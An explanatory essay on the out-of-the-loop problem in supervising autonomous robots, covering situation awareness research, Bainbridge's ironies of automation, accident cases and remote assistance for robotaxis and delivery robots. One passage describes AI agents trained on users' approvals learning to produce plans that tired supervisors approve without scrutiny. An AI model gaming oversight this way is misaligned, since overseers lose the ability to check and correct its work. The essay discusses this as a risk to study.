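# The out-of-the-loop problem in autonomous robots: why it may persist and what designers have tried against it

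## What it means to be out of the loop

The out-of-the-loop problem is that leaving work to automation makes people less able to detect a failure and take over. Psychologists and engineers first studied it in aircraft cockpits and control rooms. It now concerns robots as well, because a robot that works by itself usually still has an operator, who supervises it and helps it when it fails. The operator has little reason to follow what the robot is doing while it runs well, but suddenly needs to know when it stops.

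A hospital technician might be restocking a supply room when a phone alert reports that a delivery robot has stopped two floors up. The technician has not thought about the robot all morning. It is standing at an angle in front of a half-open door, with one drawer unlocked. It may have been entering the room or backing out to let a bed pass, and pressing "resume" is safe in only one of those cases. Operators describing real incidents also have to guess at what happened. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), a study of 16 search and rescue missions, one operator recalled a robot that came too close to some netting and "may have even started to chew it up into the tracks" before a safety operator hit the emergency stop.

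The term "loop" comes from control engineering. A control loop senses a system's state, compares it with a goal, acts to reduce the difference and senses again. A person who steers a robot with a joystick is part of the loop because they make each correction and see the result at once. When software does the steering, the loop runs without the person, who becomes a supervisor. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, quoted in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (2017), divided the supervisor's remaining work into two tasks, monitoring and taking over.

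*The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) traces the phrase to a 1972 patent on automated aircraft control, which mentions without elaborating that the human controller "could be left out of the loop". Experiments by Wickens and Kessel around 1980 found that people who had given up manual control were slower to notice a change in how the system responded, and recovered less well, than people who had kept it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) explains that an operator may notice a failure late, may not know which correction it needs, and may have forgotten how to make that correction by hand.

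There is an ambiguity in the term. The paper that did most to establish the problem is *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that Endsley and Kiris mainly had an information loop in mind, in the sense in which a colleague keeps someone "in the loop", whereas an engineer's control loop includes the power to act. A person can have either one without the other. Merat and colleagues, a working group of researchers and car manufacturers, found that even its own members disagreed about what the loop was. They settled on definitions that use both senses:

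- In the loop: the driver physically controls the vehicle and monitors the situation.
- On the loop: the driver does not control the vehicle but does monitor the situation.
- Out of the loop: the driver does not monitor the situation, whether or not the driver's hands are on the wheel.

These carry over to robots with little change. An operator who watches a robot's camera feed is on the loop, and the technician in the supply room is out of it. Merat and colleagues treat the three as regions of a continuum and also divide driving into nested loops that run at different speeds. Steering and braking take fractions of a second, a lane change takes seconds to minutes, and choosing a route can take minutes to hours. So a person who gives a robot its destinations but never watches it travel is still in the slowest loop but out of the faster ones, where robots tend to get stuck.

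According to Merat and colleagues, being out of the loop is a human factors problem only if the design requires something of the human, a qualification that matters a good deal for robots. Some systems deliberately put the person out of the loop, requiring no monitoring, only a response to a request to take over. Even with these systems, Merat and colleagues suspect that the person may in practice need to stay on the loop to be ready for the request.

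### Situation awareness

An out-of-the-loop operator lacks situation awareness, which Endsley defined in 1988 at three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation that matter, understanding what they mean, and predicting what they will do next. For example, if an inspection robot stops on a factory floor, an operator with situation awareness perceives at level 1 that it is standing by a drain, that its battery is at 40 percent and that one wheel motor is drawing far more current than the others. At level 2, the operator understands that the wheel has caught in the drain cover and that the software has cut the power to protect the motor. At level 3, the operator predicts that a restart will repeat the same move and jam the wheel harder.

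A person can have one level of situation awareness and lack the next. In a 2000 talk, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley discussed the 1995 airliner crash near Cali, Colombia. The crew meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart marked with the letter R, and entered "R" into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft banked away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice, then spent several minutes working out what had happened. Endsley classed this as a loss of level 2. The aircraft was descending the whole time. The pilots knew their altitude, but nothing indicates that they knew how close the terrain was.

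Researchers usually measure situation awareness by interrupting people. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the displays and asks the participant questions about all three levels. For a team of robots, these might be "Which robot has the lowest battery?", "Why has robot 2 slowed down?" and "Which one will reach its goal first?" The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's record. Kaber and Endsley used the method with thirty students, who had to clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the simulation froze three times at random points for questions. In the other two, the automation failed three times, and the student had to work by hand for a minute each time.

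SAGAT's strength is that it tests what people know instead of asking them how aware they feel. Its weakness is that it interrupts the task, and *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) gives this as the reason for seeking measures that don't. It also needs a simulation, because activity in a real setting such as a hospital corridor can't be frozen. Eye tracking works outside the laboratory, and studies have found that drivers look at the road less as automation increases. But gaze shows only where a person looked, and Merat and colleagues argue that monitoring a situation requires understanding how it will develop as well as attending to it.

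Workload is a separate quantity. Its standard measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also look at all 15 possible pairs of these items and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. An item's weight is the number of times the person picked it, and the overall score is the weighted average of the six ratings. Many researchers skip the pairs and take a plain average.

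Endsley's talk cites research in which people who only had to monitor reported a high workload. Watching for something that rarely happens is tiring, so automation can leave an operator both strained and badly informed.

### Where the loss comes from

Endsley and Kiris attributed the problem to several causes, which act at different speeds.

Lapses in vigilance are the quickest to show up in everyday experience. People cannot watch a display for long when almost nothing happens on it. In 1948 Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Supervising reliable automation is a similar task. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, an experiment from 2018, describes supervisors who must pick rare alerts out of noise from a system that is very unlikely to fail. Part of the lapse is mind wandering, which Gouraud, Delorme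 and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, treat as closely related to the out-of-the-loop problem. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, describes a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which 18 airline pilots reported that their thoughts had left the task 21 percent of the time when the flight went to plan and 7 percent when it did not.

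Complacency looks similar from outside, but it comes from trust. A complacent operator could pay attention but sees no need to, because the machine has always been right. Kaber and Endsley give the example of the airliner that crashed on take-off at Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats correctly. They relied on an automatic warning to alert them, but it failed, and they had not checked for themselves. Such trust builds up with every uneventful run, over hours in an experiment and over weeks or months at work. It is also partly reasonable, because an operator who checked a nearly faultless robot every minute would waste most of the time spent checking.

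Passive processing begins as soon as the person hands over the work. Someone who plans a robot's route has to look at the map, weigh the alternatives and remember why they rejected one, while someone who only approves the route can skip nearly all of that. Kaber and Endsley describe this second role as observing another controller's actions and agreeing or disagreeing with them, and argue that it does not build the understanding needed for recovery. Even an attentive and suspicious supervisor may therefore know less than a person doing the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same shift in software developers who review code that AI agents have written.

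Feedback also changes at the moment of handover. A remote operator looking at a status light can't feel a soft tyre the way a driver does through the steering wheel. Automation can even hide a fault by correcting for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that was gradually losing power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot kept compensating, so the pilot noticed nothing until the autopilot reached the point of failure. The jet then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Similarly, a robot whose software steers against a dragging wheel looks normal to its operator until the software can no longer correct for the drag.

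Skill loss takes months or years. Gawron describes two studies of it that do not quite agree. Young, Fanjoy and Suckow had instructors rate 110 professional pilots in simulated flights, and found that those who used automation had weaker manual flying skills and checked their instruments less effectively. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their instrument scanning and aircraft handling had held up, but their thinking skills had declined, making them worse at navigating without the flight computer and at recognising failures. If Casner's pattern is the general one, robot operators could lose the skills they need most, because freeing a stuck robot is mostly diagnosis and takes little manual skill.

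These problems develop at different speeds, which limits what experiments can show. An hour-long session can fully capture passive processing and altered feedback, as well as the beginnings of lost vigilance. Researchers can learn almost nothing from it about an operator who has not had to rescue a robot for months.

### The experiment of 1995

Endsley and Kiris wanted to know which of these causes was at work, and whether giving operators a larger share of the decisions would protect them. They used a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from stored rules, gave advice. *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft* (Endsley and Kiris, 1993) describes a task of this kind from an earlier experiment. A driver who is running late and can use only four gallons of fuel must choose between a freeway, a two-lane highway and a main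 road. One route takes 2 hours 10 minutes but uses 4.2 gallons. Another takes 2 hours 30 minutes and uses 3.2 gallons, and the expert system gives it a 63 percent probability of being the best choice.

For the 1995 study they varied how much of the decision belonged to the person. Gawron sets out the five conditions:

| Condition | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | Nothing | Decides and acts |
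| Decision support | Suggests | Decides and acts |
| Consensual AI | Decides and acts, with consent | Agrees or refuses |
| Monitored AI | Decides and acts | Can veto |
| Full automation | Decides and acts | Nothing |

Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had worked with automation took longer to decide, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. In the chart Gawron reproduces, people who had worked manually had the highest share of correct responses, and those who had worked under full automation had the lowest.

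The awareness scores suggested passive processing. Participants with automation did about as well as the others on level 1, the plain facts of the situation, but worse on level 2, what those facts meant for their goals. If their vigilance had lapsed, or if they had trusted the system too much to look, they should have missed the facts as well. They had evidently taken in the information without working on it. The abstract calls the shift from active to passive processing "most likely responsible" for the lower awareness. This is an argument by elimination from a short task on a screen, and vigilance or complacency might matter more over a long shift. Choosing a route is also unlike freeing a jammed wheel. Still, the result suggests that telling operators to pay attention may not solve the problem, since these participants apparently did.

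### Levels and stages of automation

The five conditions are an example of levels of automation, which are ways of dividing work between person and machine, from manual control to full automation. Gawron reprints a longer, ten-level scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows the person a limited time to veto. From level 7 upwards it acts on its own, and the levels differ only in what it tells the person, until at level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

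A single scale of automation can't show that a machine does all of one part of a job and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A pipe-inspection robot might film the pipe and mark possible cracks by itself, leave an engineer to choose what to repair, and then do the repair without help. Its automation is low in the third stage and high in the other three. Researchers also combine levels and stages into one ranking, the degree of automation.

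Kaber and Endsley divide the work slightly differently, into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They assign each function to the person, the computer or both. Their ten levels of automation include "batch processing", in which the person makes the plan and the computer carries it out, and "supervisory control", in which the computer does both and the person only shares the monitoring.

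On the scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the hospital robot belongs at level 9, where the computer informs the human "only if it, the computer, decides to". All four stages run without the technician until the software detects a fault it cannot clear. The technician first hears about the robot's morning when the software reports that fault.

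## The argument that better robots will still need human rescue

The obvious remedy for the technician's trouble is a delivery robot that gets stuck less often. Schuster, Jentsch and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact Of Type And Level Of Automation On Situation Awareness*, described why the out-of-the-loop problem may exist in future robots all the same. A companion paper by Schuster and Jentsch (2013), in *Increasing Robot Autonomy Effectively Using the Science of Teams*, explains where the failures would come from. Together the two papers make an argument in four steps:

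1. As robots become more autonomous, their operators can attend to tasks of their own.
2. Robots may nevertheless go on facing uncertainty in what they sense and what they decide.
3. Some failures and unexpected events will therefore fall to people.
4. Those people can lack situation awareness when they have to help, because the robot's autonomy has let them attend to something else.

Step 4 follows from the benefit in step 1. A hospital buys a delivery robot so that the technician can do other work, and that work keeps the technician from seeing what the robot did that morning. The participants in the 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris at least had the automated task in front of them. Schuster and colleagues consider an operator who has a separate job and isn't expected to monitor the robot, so better vigilance would not help that operator.

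Schuster and Jentsch add detail to step 4. They cite a study by Johnson and colleagues in which more autonomy made a robot less of a burden to its operator but also more opaque. They expect that an operator who has to choose between working on the mission and interacting with the robot will interact as little as possible. To avoid forcing this choice, they propose giving the person and the robot work that depends on each other. Because robots bring the most benefit in work that is unsafe or undesirable for people, the operator will often be somewhere else and unable to walk over and look.

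Both papers use cautious wording. Robots "may" continue to face uncertainty, and operators "can" end up without awareness. Neither paper estimates how often future robots would fail, so the argument is about what kind of problem will persist and leaves open how large it will be.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Thirty years earlier, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made much the same argument about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argues that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to remove the person from the system, but still leave the operator every task they can't think how to automate. The result is "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody chose to suit people's strengths and that may come with little support. These tasks are likely to be hard, because they are the ones the designer couldn't work out how to automate.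 This gives a reason for step 3 that does not depend on sensors or software.

Bainbridge also explained why a person can't take over again without preparation. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they took in the readings and also made predictions and decisions that they would need later. An operator who responds to an alarm hasn't had that time, and must either act on very little information or spend time finding out more.

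Supervisors may also lose the skill they need to take over. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and it settles smoothly. Inexperienced operators overshoot, correct too far and send it swinging around the target. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may again control the process like an inexperienced one, and will also find it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Yet people take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they ought to be more skilled than average. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never have done so. A company that hires people who have never driven a robot to supervise its robots could have the same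 problem.

Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the largest investment in training, because the work itself no longer provides practice.

In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Barry Strauch (2017) compared these predictions with later accidents. He had worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board and helped investigate several of them. One of these accidents involved the cruise ship *Crown Princess*. The captain and the staff captain had switched on an automatic navigation system with a sea-state setting that did not match the actual conditions. The ship began to wander. To silence the alarms, they raised the limit on how far the system could steer, which made the wandering worse. They then handed over to the second mate and left the bridge.

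Within minutes the turns grew even larger. The second mate, who knew nothing about the settings, followed the usual advice for such situations and switched off the automation to steer by hand. But each correction made the next swing bigger, until the ship heeled over by 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. The second mate was attentive and willing to act, but did not know what had happened in the previous 17 minutes, so a sensible action made things worse.

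The operators in another of Strauch's cases worked at a distance, as many robot operators do. In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan. Alarms sounded almost at once in the control centre, hundreds of miles away in Edmonton, Canada. The operators thought the cause was a column separation, a break in the flow that can occur where a pipeline rises and falls with the land. The remedy is more pressure, so they ran the pumps twice and forced more oil out through the hole. They called in supervisors, who agreed with the diagnosis. The mistake lasted more than 17 hours, until a company employee reported from the site. By then the pipeline had spilled over 800,000 gallons.

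Strauch chose these accidents because they fit Bainbridge's description, so they can't show how often operator interventions lead to such accidents. But the problem clearly persisted despite much research. Part of the reason was economic. Bainbridge had suggested letting operators run the system by hand for a short period each shift. Strauch points out that training costs money and brings in no revenue, and that an airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013 had discouraged its pilots from even occasional manual flying.

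### Endsley's conundrum

In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) argued that as a system gains autonomy and becomes more reliable and robust, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over. This "automation conundrum" is the best-known modern form of the argument.

On Endsley's account, the damage continues after people stop working by hand, and each improvement in the machine leaves its operator a little less ready to take over. Bainbridge's argument would hold even if the damage happened only once, when the manual work stopped. A news release about the paper, *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), attributes the continuing decline to complacency, misplaced trust and boredom, which all get worse as the automation gets better.

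Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, illustrated the difficulty with early figures from self-driving car tests in California on disengagements, the occasions when automated driving stops and a person takes control. Google's cars, later Waymo's, drove 1,244 miles per disengagement in 2015 and 5,596 in 2017, more than four times as far. Endsley compared these figures with the rate for human drivers, who crashed about once every 491,641 miles. The comparison is loose, since most disengagements would presumably not have ended in a crash. Still, it illustrates an uncomfortable stage of development, when a machine is reliable enough for its supervisor to become inattentive but still needs supervision.

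Under the conundrum, operators' readiness falls as reliability rises, but it does not specify by how much. Endsley expected this to undermine safety only "as long as human oversight of autonomous systems and intervention is required". If a robot needs no oversight, an unready operator does no harm.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make the same argument about software agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They add that the damage can compound. If a developer trains an agent on its users' approvals, a tired supervisor's careless approval counts as a success, and the agent may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny. To the objection that better-behaved AI will make oversight obsolete, they reply that it relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that failures are a normal part of acting in human surroundings. The same objection and reply could apply to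 robots.

### What would prove the argument wrong

The argument needs two premises. Some failures must remain however good robots become, and people must be the ones to deal with them.

The first premise would be false if robots could work for years in ordinary, changing surroundings without ever getting into trouble they could not get out of. Even if that happened, it would be hard to establish. Under a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three, *n* trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ten thousand delivery runs without a stoppage would therefore leave open a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a group of hospitals making 1,000 runs a day could still expect a stoppage every three or four days. The rule also assumes that future runs resemble past ones, but building work or a new type of bed can make them different.

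Robots could do without human rescue in practice before their failure rate reached zero, if failures became so rare that nobody would pay for a person to be on call. Companies that operate robotaxis and delivery robots still employ people to step in, so for now the premise that robots need human rescue holds in those businesses.

The second premise would be false if robots still failed but recovered without human help, at a cost and speed their owners could accept. One could test this by removing the operators and counting the robots that stayed stuck. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) says that robots can detect and resolve some failures on their own, but that most failures in complex and dynamic tasks still need a person. The paper makes this claim in its introduction and gives no number for it.

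People may also stay for reasons unrelated to what machines can do. Bainbridge noted that automating a rarely used mode of operation may cost more than the product is worth, and that the public may refuse to accept a dangerous system with no human in it. Strauch concludes that the ironies will probably not go away, because regulators, companies and consumers will insist on a human operator until developers can give credible assurance that a system is free of anomalies. The second premise would then hold even where the technology no longer required an operator, and an operator kept mainly for reassurance would be just as badly placed to help.

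### Stopping, self-repair and replacement

Most of the robots in this discussion can stop and wait, which an airliner can't do. Bainbridge accepted in 1983 that a system should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) describes such a robot, whose operator can take remote control when the automatic bolting fails. The rescue can fail too, and in one of 20 manual trials the robot collided with itself. But a failed rescue leaves the robot stopped and the operator informed, so the operator can try again or plan the task differently. If nothing gets worse while the operator thinks, low situation awareness does little harm beyond the delay. This objection applies to many robots, because being able to stop removes much of the danger.

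Stopping works less well where a stationary robot is in the way. The hospital robot is harmless in front of a supply cupboard, but not in front of a door through which someone needs to push a bed. A car that stops in a traffic lane can be hit from behind. Some machines can't simply stop. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and a large ship travels a long way after its engines stop. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which deals with autonomous ships, warns that remote operators need time and information to avoid a collision. They may misunderstand the limits of the automation and miss a narrow window for retaking control.

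Bainbridge's answer for such cases depended on how fast things go wrong. If a process can safely run on for several minutes, the operator has time to diagnose the problem and shut the process down by hand. With somewhat faster failures, people may be able to gain time with responses they have drilled until they need no thought, but this requires frequent practice on a realistic simulator. If everything happens within a few seconds, the response must be automatic. If designers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the plant. By the same reasoning, a designer should not count on a remote person to keep a robot from falling or prevent an imminent collision, however good the display.

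After a safe stop, a robot still has to start again. *Automated vehicles* (2026) considers cars that have reached a "minimal risk condition", the technical term for such a stop, and gives a human takeover limited prospects of success because the situation and the task are so complex. This assessment supports the claim that out-of-the-loop people are poor rescuers, but it also gives manufacturers a strong reason to stop relying on them.

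A robot could avoid relying on human rescue by repairing the situation itself, and some robots already can, up to a point. *Recova* (2026) describes a system that clears up after a robot's mistakes but turns to an operator if it has no suitable skill or its attempt fails. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a robot failed in 48 test scenes both with and without an AI supervisor. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, explains that recovery is harder for a robot than for a program because restarting software does not restore a physical state, such as by mending a vial the robot has dropped. The robot has to be able to reach a position from which it can still complete the task.

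The usual reply to self-repair, following Bainbridge, is that software will clear the easy failures first and leave the operator with fewer but harder cases. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out those cases becoming so rare that they hardly matter. *Automated vehicles* recommends more redundancy, including in the power supply, and then concludes that residual uncertainties are "probably unavoidable", but it doesn't estimate how large they would be.

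Finally, an owner can replace a failed robot. A warehouse with forty identical carts can send another one and collect the broken one in the evening. For cheap robots in accessible places, this objection largely succeeds. It is weaker when the robot is blocking the only aisle or carrying something that a patient needs now. Replacement also doesn't help when the cause lies in the surroundings. If the first robot got stuck at a reflective glass door, an identical one probably will too. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and *Automated vehicles* recommends diversity in design to protect against it. Replacement is also difficult in areas too dangerous for people, where Schuster and Jentsch think robots are most useful, because nobody can safely collect the broken robot.

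The argument is therefore strongest for robots that are hard to reach or replace and are unsafe or expensive to stop, and it hardly matters for a small vacuum cleaner under a sofa.

### Fewer failures, handled worse

Even if both premises hold and operators become less ready as robots improve, better robots need not do more harm, because they also fail less often. The number of failures that end badly is the number of failures multiplied by the share that people handle badly. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

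| Illustrative case | Failures a year | Share handled badly | Failures that end badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original robots | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Ten times as reliable, much worse recovery | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Ten times as reliable, every recovery fails | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Twice as reliable, somewhat worse recovery | 50 | 20% | 10 |

In the second row, operators are five times as likely to mishandle a failure, but the number of bad outcomes still halves. With these starting figures, worse recovery would cancel the tenfold gain in reliability only if every recovery failed. More generally, if failures become *k* times rarer, the share handled badly must become *k* times larger to cancel the gain.

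The conundrum has more force in the last row, where the improvement only halves the failures and operators would wipe it out by becoming twice as bad. It also has more force when operators start out very good. If they mishandled just 2 percent of failures, slipping to 20 percent would cancel a tenfold gain, which is far easier to imagine than operators mishandling every failure. An organisation with skilled, practised operators therefore has more to lose from automation than one whose operators were already poor.

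The table also assumes that every badly handled failure does equal harm. If self-repair removes the mild failures, the remaining ones may be worse. In the second row, they would have to be twice as harmful on average to bring total harm back to its original level. Total harm could also return to that level if a company buys more robots, as it may well do once they are more reliable. Twice as many robots would have 20 failures a year, of which 10 would end badly, even though each robot would be safer.

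*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) sets out an expected-value test for deciding whether a person or a machine should respond to failures. The test weighs how likely a failure is, how often each would miss one or raise a false alarm, and how much is gained by right decisions and lost by wrong ones. As failures become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of calls for help. If one run in 100 ends in a real failure, and the software wrongly calls for help on 1 percent of the other 99, the operator will get about as many false calls as real ones. At one failure in 1,000 runs, with the same false-alarm rate, about ten calls in eleven will be false. An operator with other work to do will soon take the calls less seriously.

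The conundrum gives a reason to expect that people will handle the remaining failures worse, but it does not show that more autonomy is less safe overall. Accidents became rarer over the same decades in which, by Strauch's account, the ironies remained unresolved. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were common in the United States. By 2017, when Strauch was writing, the last two fatal commercial accidents there had happened in 2009 and 2013, and refineries and nuclear power stations had also become safer. Strauch credits better procedures, oversight and training as well as more reliable hardware and software, so automation was not the only cause of the improvement.

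## Remote staff behind robotaxis and delivery robots

Robotaxis and delivery robots test the argument in practice, because companies run them on public streets every day with no driver on board. In February 2026 Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, was giving over 400,000 rides a week with about 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). When one of these cars can't continue, the person who helps usually wasn't watching it beforehand.

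### How a stuck vehicle gets help

A person can advise the vehicle remotely, drive it remotely, or go to it. Advising it is called remote assistance, and the vehicle keeps control of its own movement while receiving information. Most American robotaxi companies say they work this way. US Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven of them about it in February 2026, and his office's later report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, found that remote staff generally do not steer, brake or accelerate.

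Teleoperation means driving a vehicle from a distance. Tesla told the senator that its staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide also use teleoperation, and the delivery robot company Coco is developing software that learns from each human takeover. A teleoperator has to follow the vehicle's surroundings continuously, through video that always arrives slightly late. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour and about four metres at 30.

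Going to the vehicle is slow, but the helper can see the problem directly. Waymo tells passengers that if their car can't go on, its roadside team will reach them within a few minutes and drive them to their destination. In practice the helper may be whoever is nearest. *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026) reports that a police officer got into a Waymo and drove it out of the way during the confusion around a shooting in Austin, Texas. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) mentions a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed stuck delivery robots. San Francisco officials have complained that this sort of help is not their job. At a hearing described by the SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo agreed that there was too much reliance on emergency crews to remove its cars.

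### One request, from the call to moving off

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that comes to a construction site where the traffic cones form an unusual pattern. The software can't determine which lane the cones are meant to close, so it sends a question to a remote agent. The agent opens live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional model of what the software has detected. They can also rewind the video to see how the situation arose, which gives them a little of the history that Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to collect.

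In this case, the agent replies by confirming which lane is closed. In harder cases, the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it. The software keeps analyzing the scene while it waits, and Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the situation itself before anyone helps. If an answer arrives, the software checks it against its own information and can reject it. If the car still can't continue, the roadside team collects it.

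Sending the messages takes very little of this time. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Any long wait must come from finding a free agent or from the agent working out what is going on.

Waymo describes this arrangement as "advice, not control", and the companies have a serious case for it. A remote assistant never takes over the driving, so does not need practised driving skills. The car's question shows the assistant which part of the scene to look at, and the car can usually stand still while the assistant thinks. The software is supposed to reject bad answers, and all seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

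Changing Lanes compares the work to air traffic control. Like controllers, Waymo's agents do not steer the vehicles, but controllers follow their aircraft continuously and the agents do not. Waymo rejects a comparison with airline dispatchers because dispatchers monitor a flight from start to finish. In Merat and colleagues' terms, Waymo has deliberately put its agents out of the loop, but the design still requires them to answer correctly.

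The importance of that answer is disputed. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in the safety of self-driving cars, suggests that a Waymo waiting for help may in effect drop to a lower level of automation for a few tens of seconds. On the industry's standard scale, a Level 4 car handles everything within set limits and needs no human, while a Level 2 car needs a person to supervise it. If Koopman is right, the assistant briefly has to supervise a car they had not been watching a minute earlier.

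### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it, as Texas law requires. The software then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

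This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The findings are preliminary, and the board had not determined the probable cause when it released them. Nobody was hurt. Human drivers in five other vehicles also passed the bus.

Of the incidents here, this one looks most like lost operator awareness. The car had correctly stopped, but it passed the bus illegally after the agent gave it the wrong answer. Someone who had watched the bus pull up and its stop arms swing out is unlikely to have given that answer. The board has not explained why the agent got it wrong. The agent may have missed the lights, which would be a failure at level 1 of situation awareness, or may have seen them and misjudged what they meant. Four cars had already driven past the bus by the time the agent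 replied, which may also have misled the agent. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection might have delivered an outdated picture. An ordinary delay of 150 milliseconds would not explain the error, because the bus still had its stop arms out when the car drove away.

The incident also shows a weakness in the promise that a car will reject bad advice. Software can reject an answer that contradicts something it has detected, such as an instruction to drive into a wall, but it is much less able to reject an answer about something it could not determine itself. The Waymo sent the question because its software could not determine whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for overruling the reply.

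Waymo cars had passed school buses before the 12 January incident. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company had found a software fault that contributed to those earlier incidents, in which cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then carried on. Waymo changed the software in November 2025, and the recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The earlier incidents are therefore evidence of the software's limits, while the one on 12 January also required a human mistake.

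One wrong answer isn't enough to judge how reliable remote assistants are. Calculating their error rate would require knowing how many questions they answer, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff step in.

A remote assistant who is asked a narrow question doesn't have to drive, but still has to understand the scene. The narrow question may make that harder, because the assistant can answer with a quick yes or no about a single detail and has no other reason to look around.

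### More robots for each operator

Companies have a strong reason to stop having staff watch the robots, because each person can then look after many more. The clearest figures come from Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food delivery service Baemin. Its robots carry groceries from a store in Seoul's Gangnam district. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports the company's results after nearly two years. The per-robot distances in this table are calculated from the other figures.

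| | At launch, February 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in service | 4 | More than 20 |
| Autonomous distance per month | 56 km | More than 7,000 km |
| Autonomous distance per robot per month | 14 km | About 350 km |
| Robots per operator | 2 or 3 | More than 20 |
| Human interventions per delivery | Starting level | About one eighth of that |

Despite the headline, the 99.2 percent is a share of distance, not of journeys. The remaining 0.8 percent comes to about 56 kilometres a month at the present rate, the same distance the robots drove in their entire first month. That distance could be spread over most deliveries or concentrated in a few bad ones. It also excludes any time a robot spends standing still, waiting for help.

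Calls per delivery fell to an eighth of their earlier level, but the number of robots per operator rose about eightfold, from two or three to 20. If each robot makes as many deliveries as before, each operator still receives about as many calls.

Deliveries per robot have probably risen, though. Each robot now covers some 25 times the distance it did in the first month, while the average distance per order grew by only 17 percent between March 2025 and October 2026. These figures would mean about 21 times as many deliveries per robot and calls per operator, but the first month is a poor baseline because each robot averaged only half a kilometre a day. *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상* (전, 2026) reports a smaller increase, with about 3.4 times as many orders in June 2026 as a year earlier, while the fleet was also growing. Each operator's load may have stayed level or grown several times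 over.
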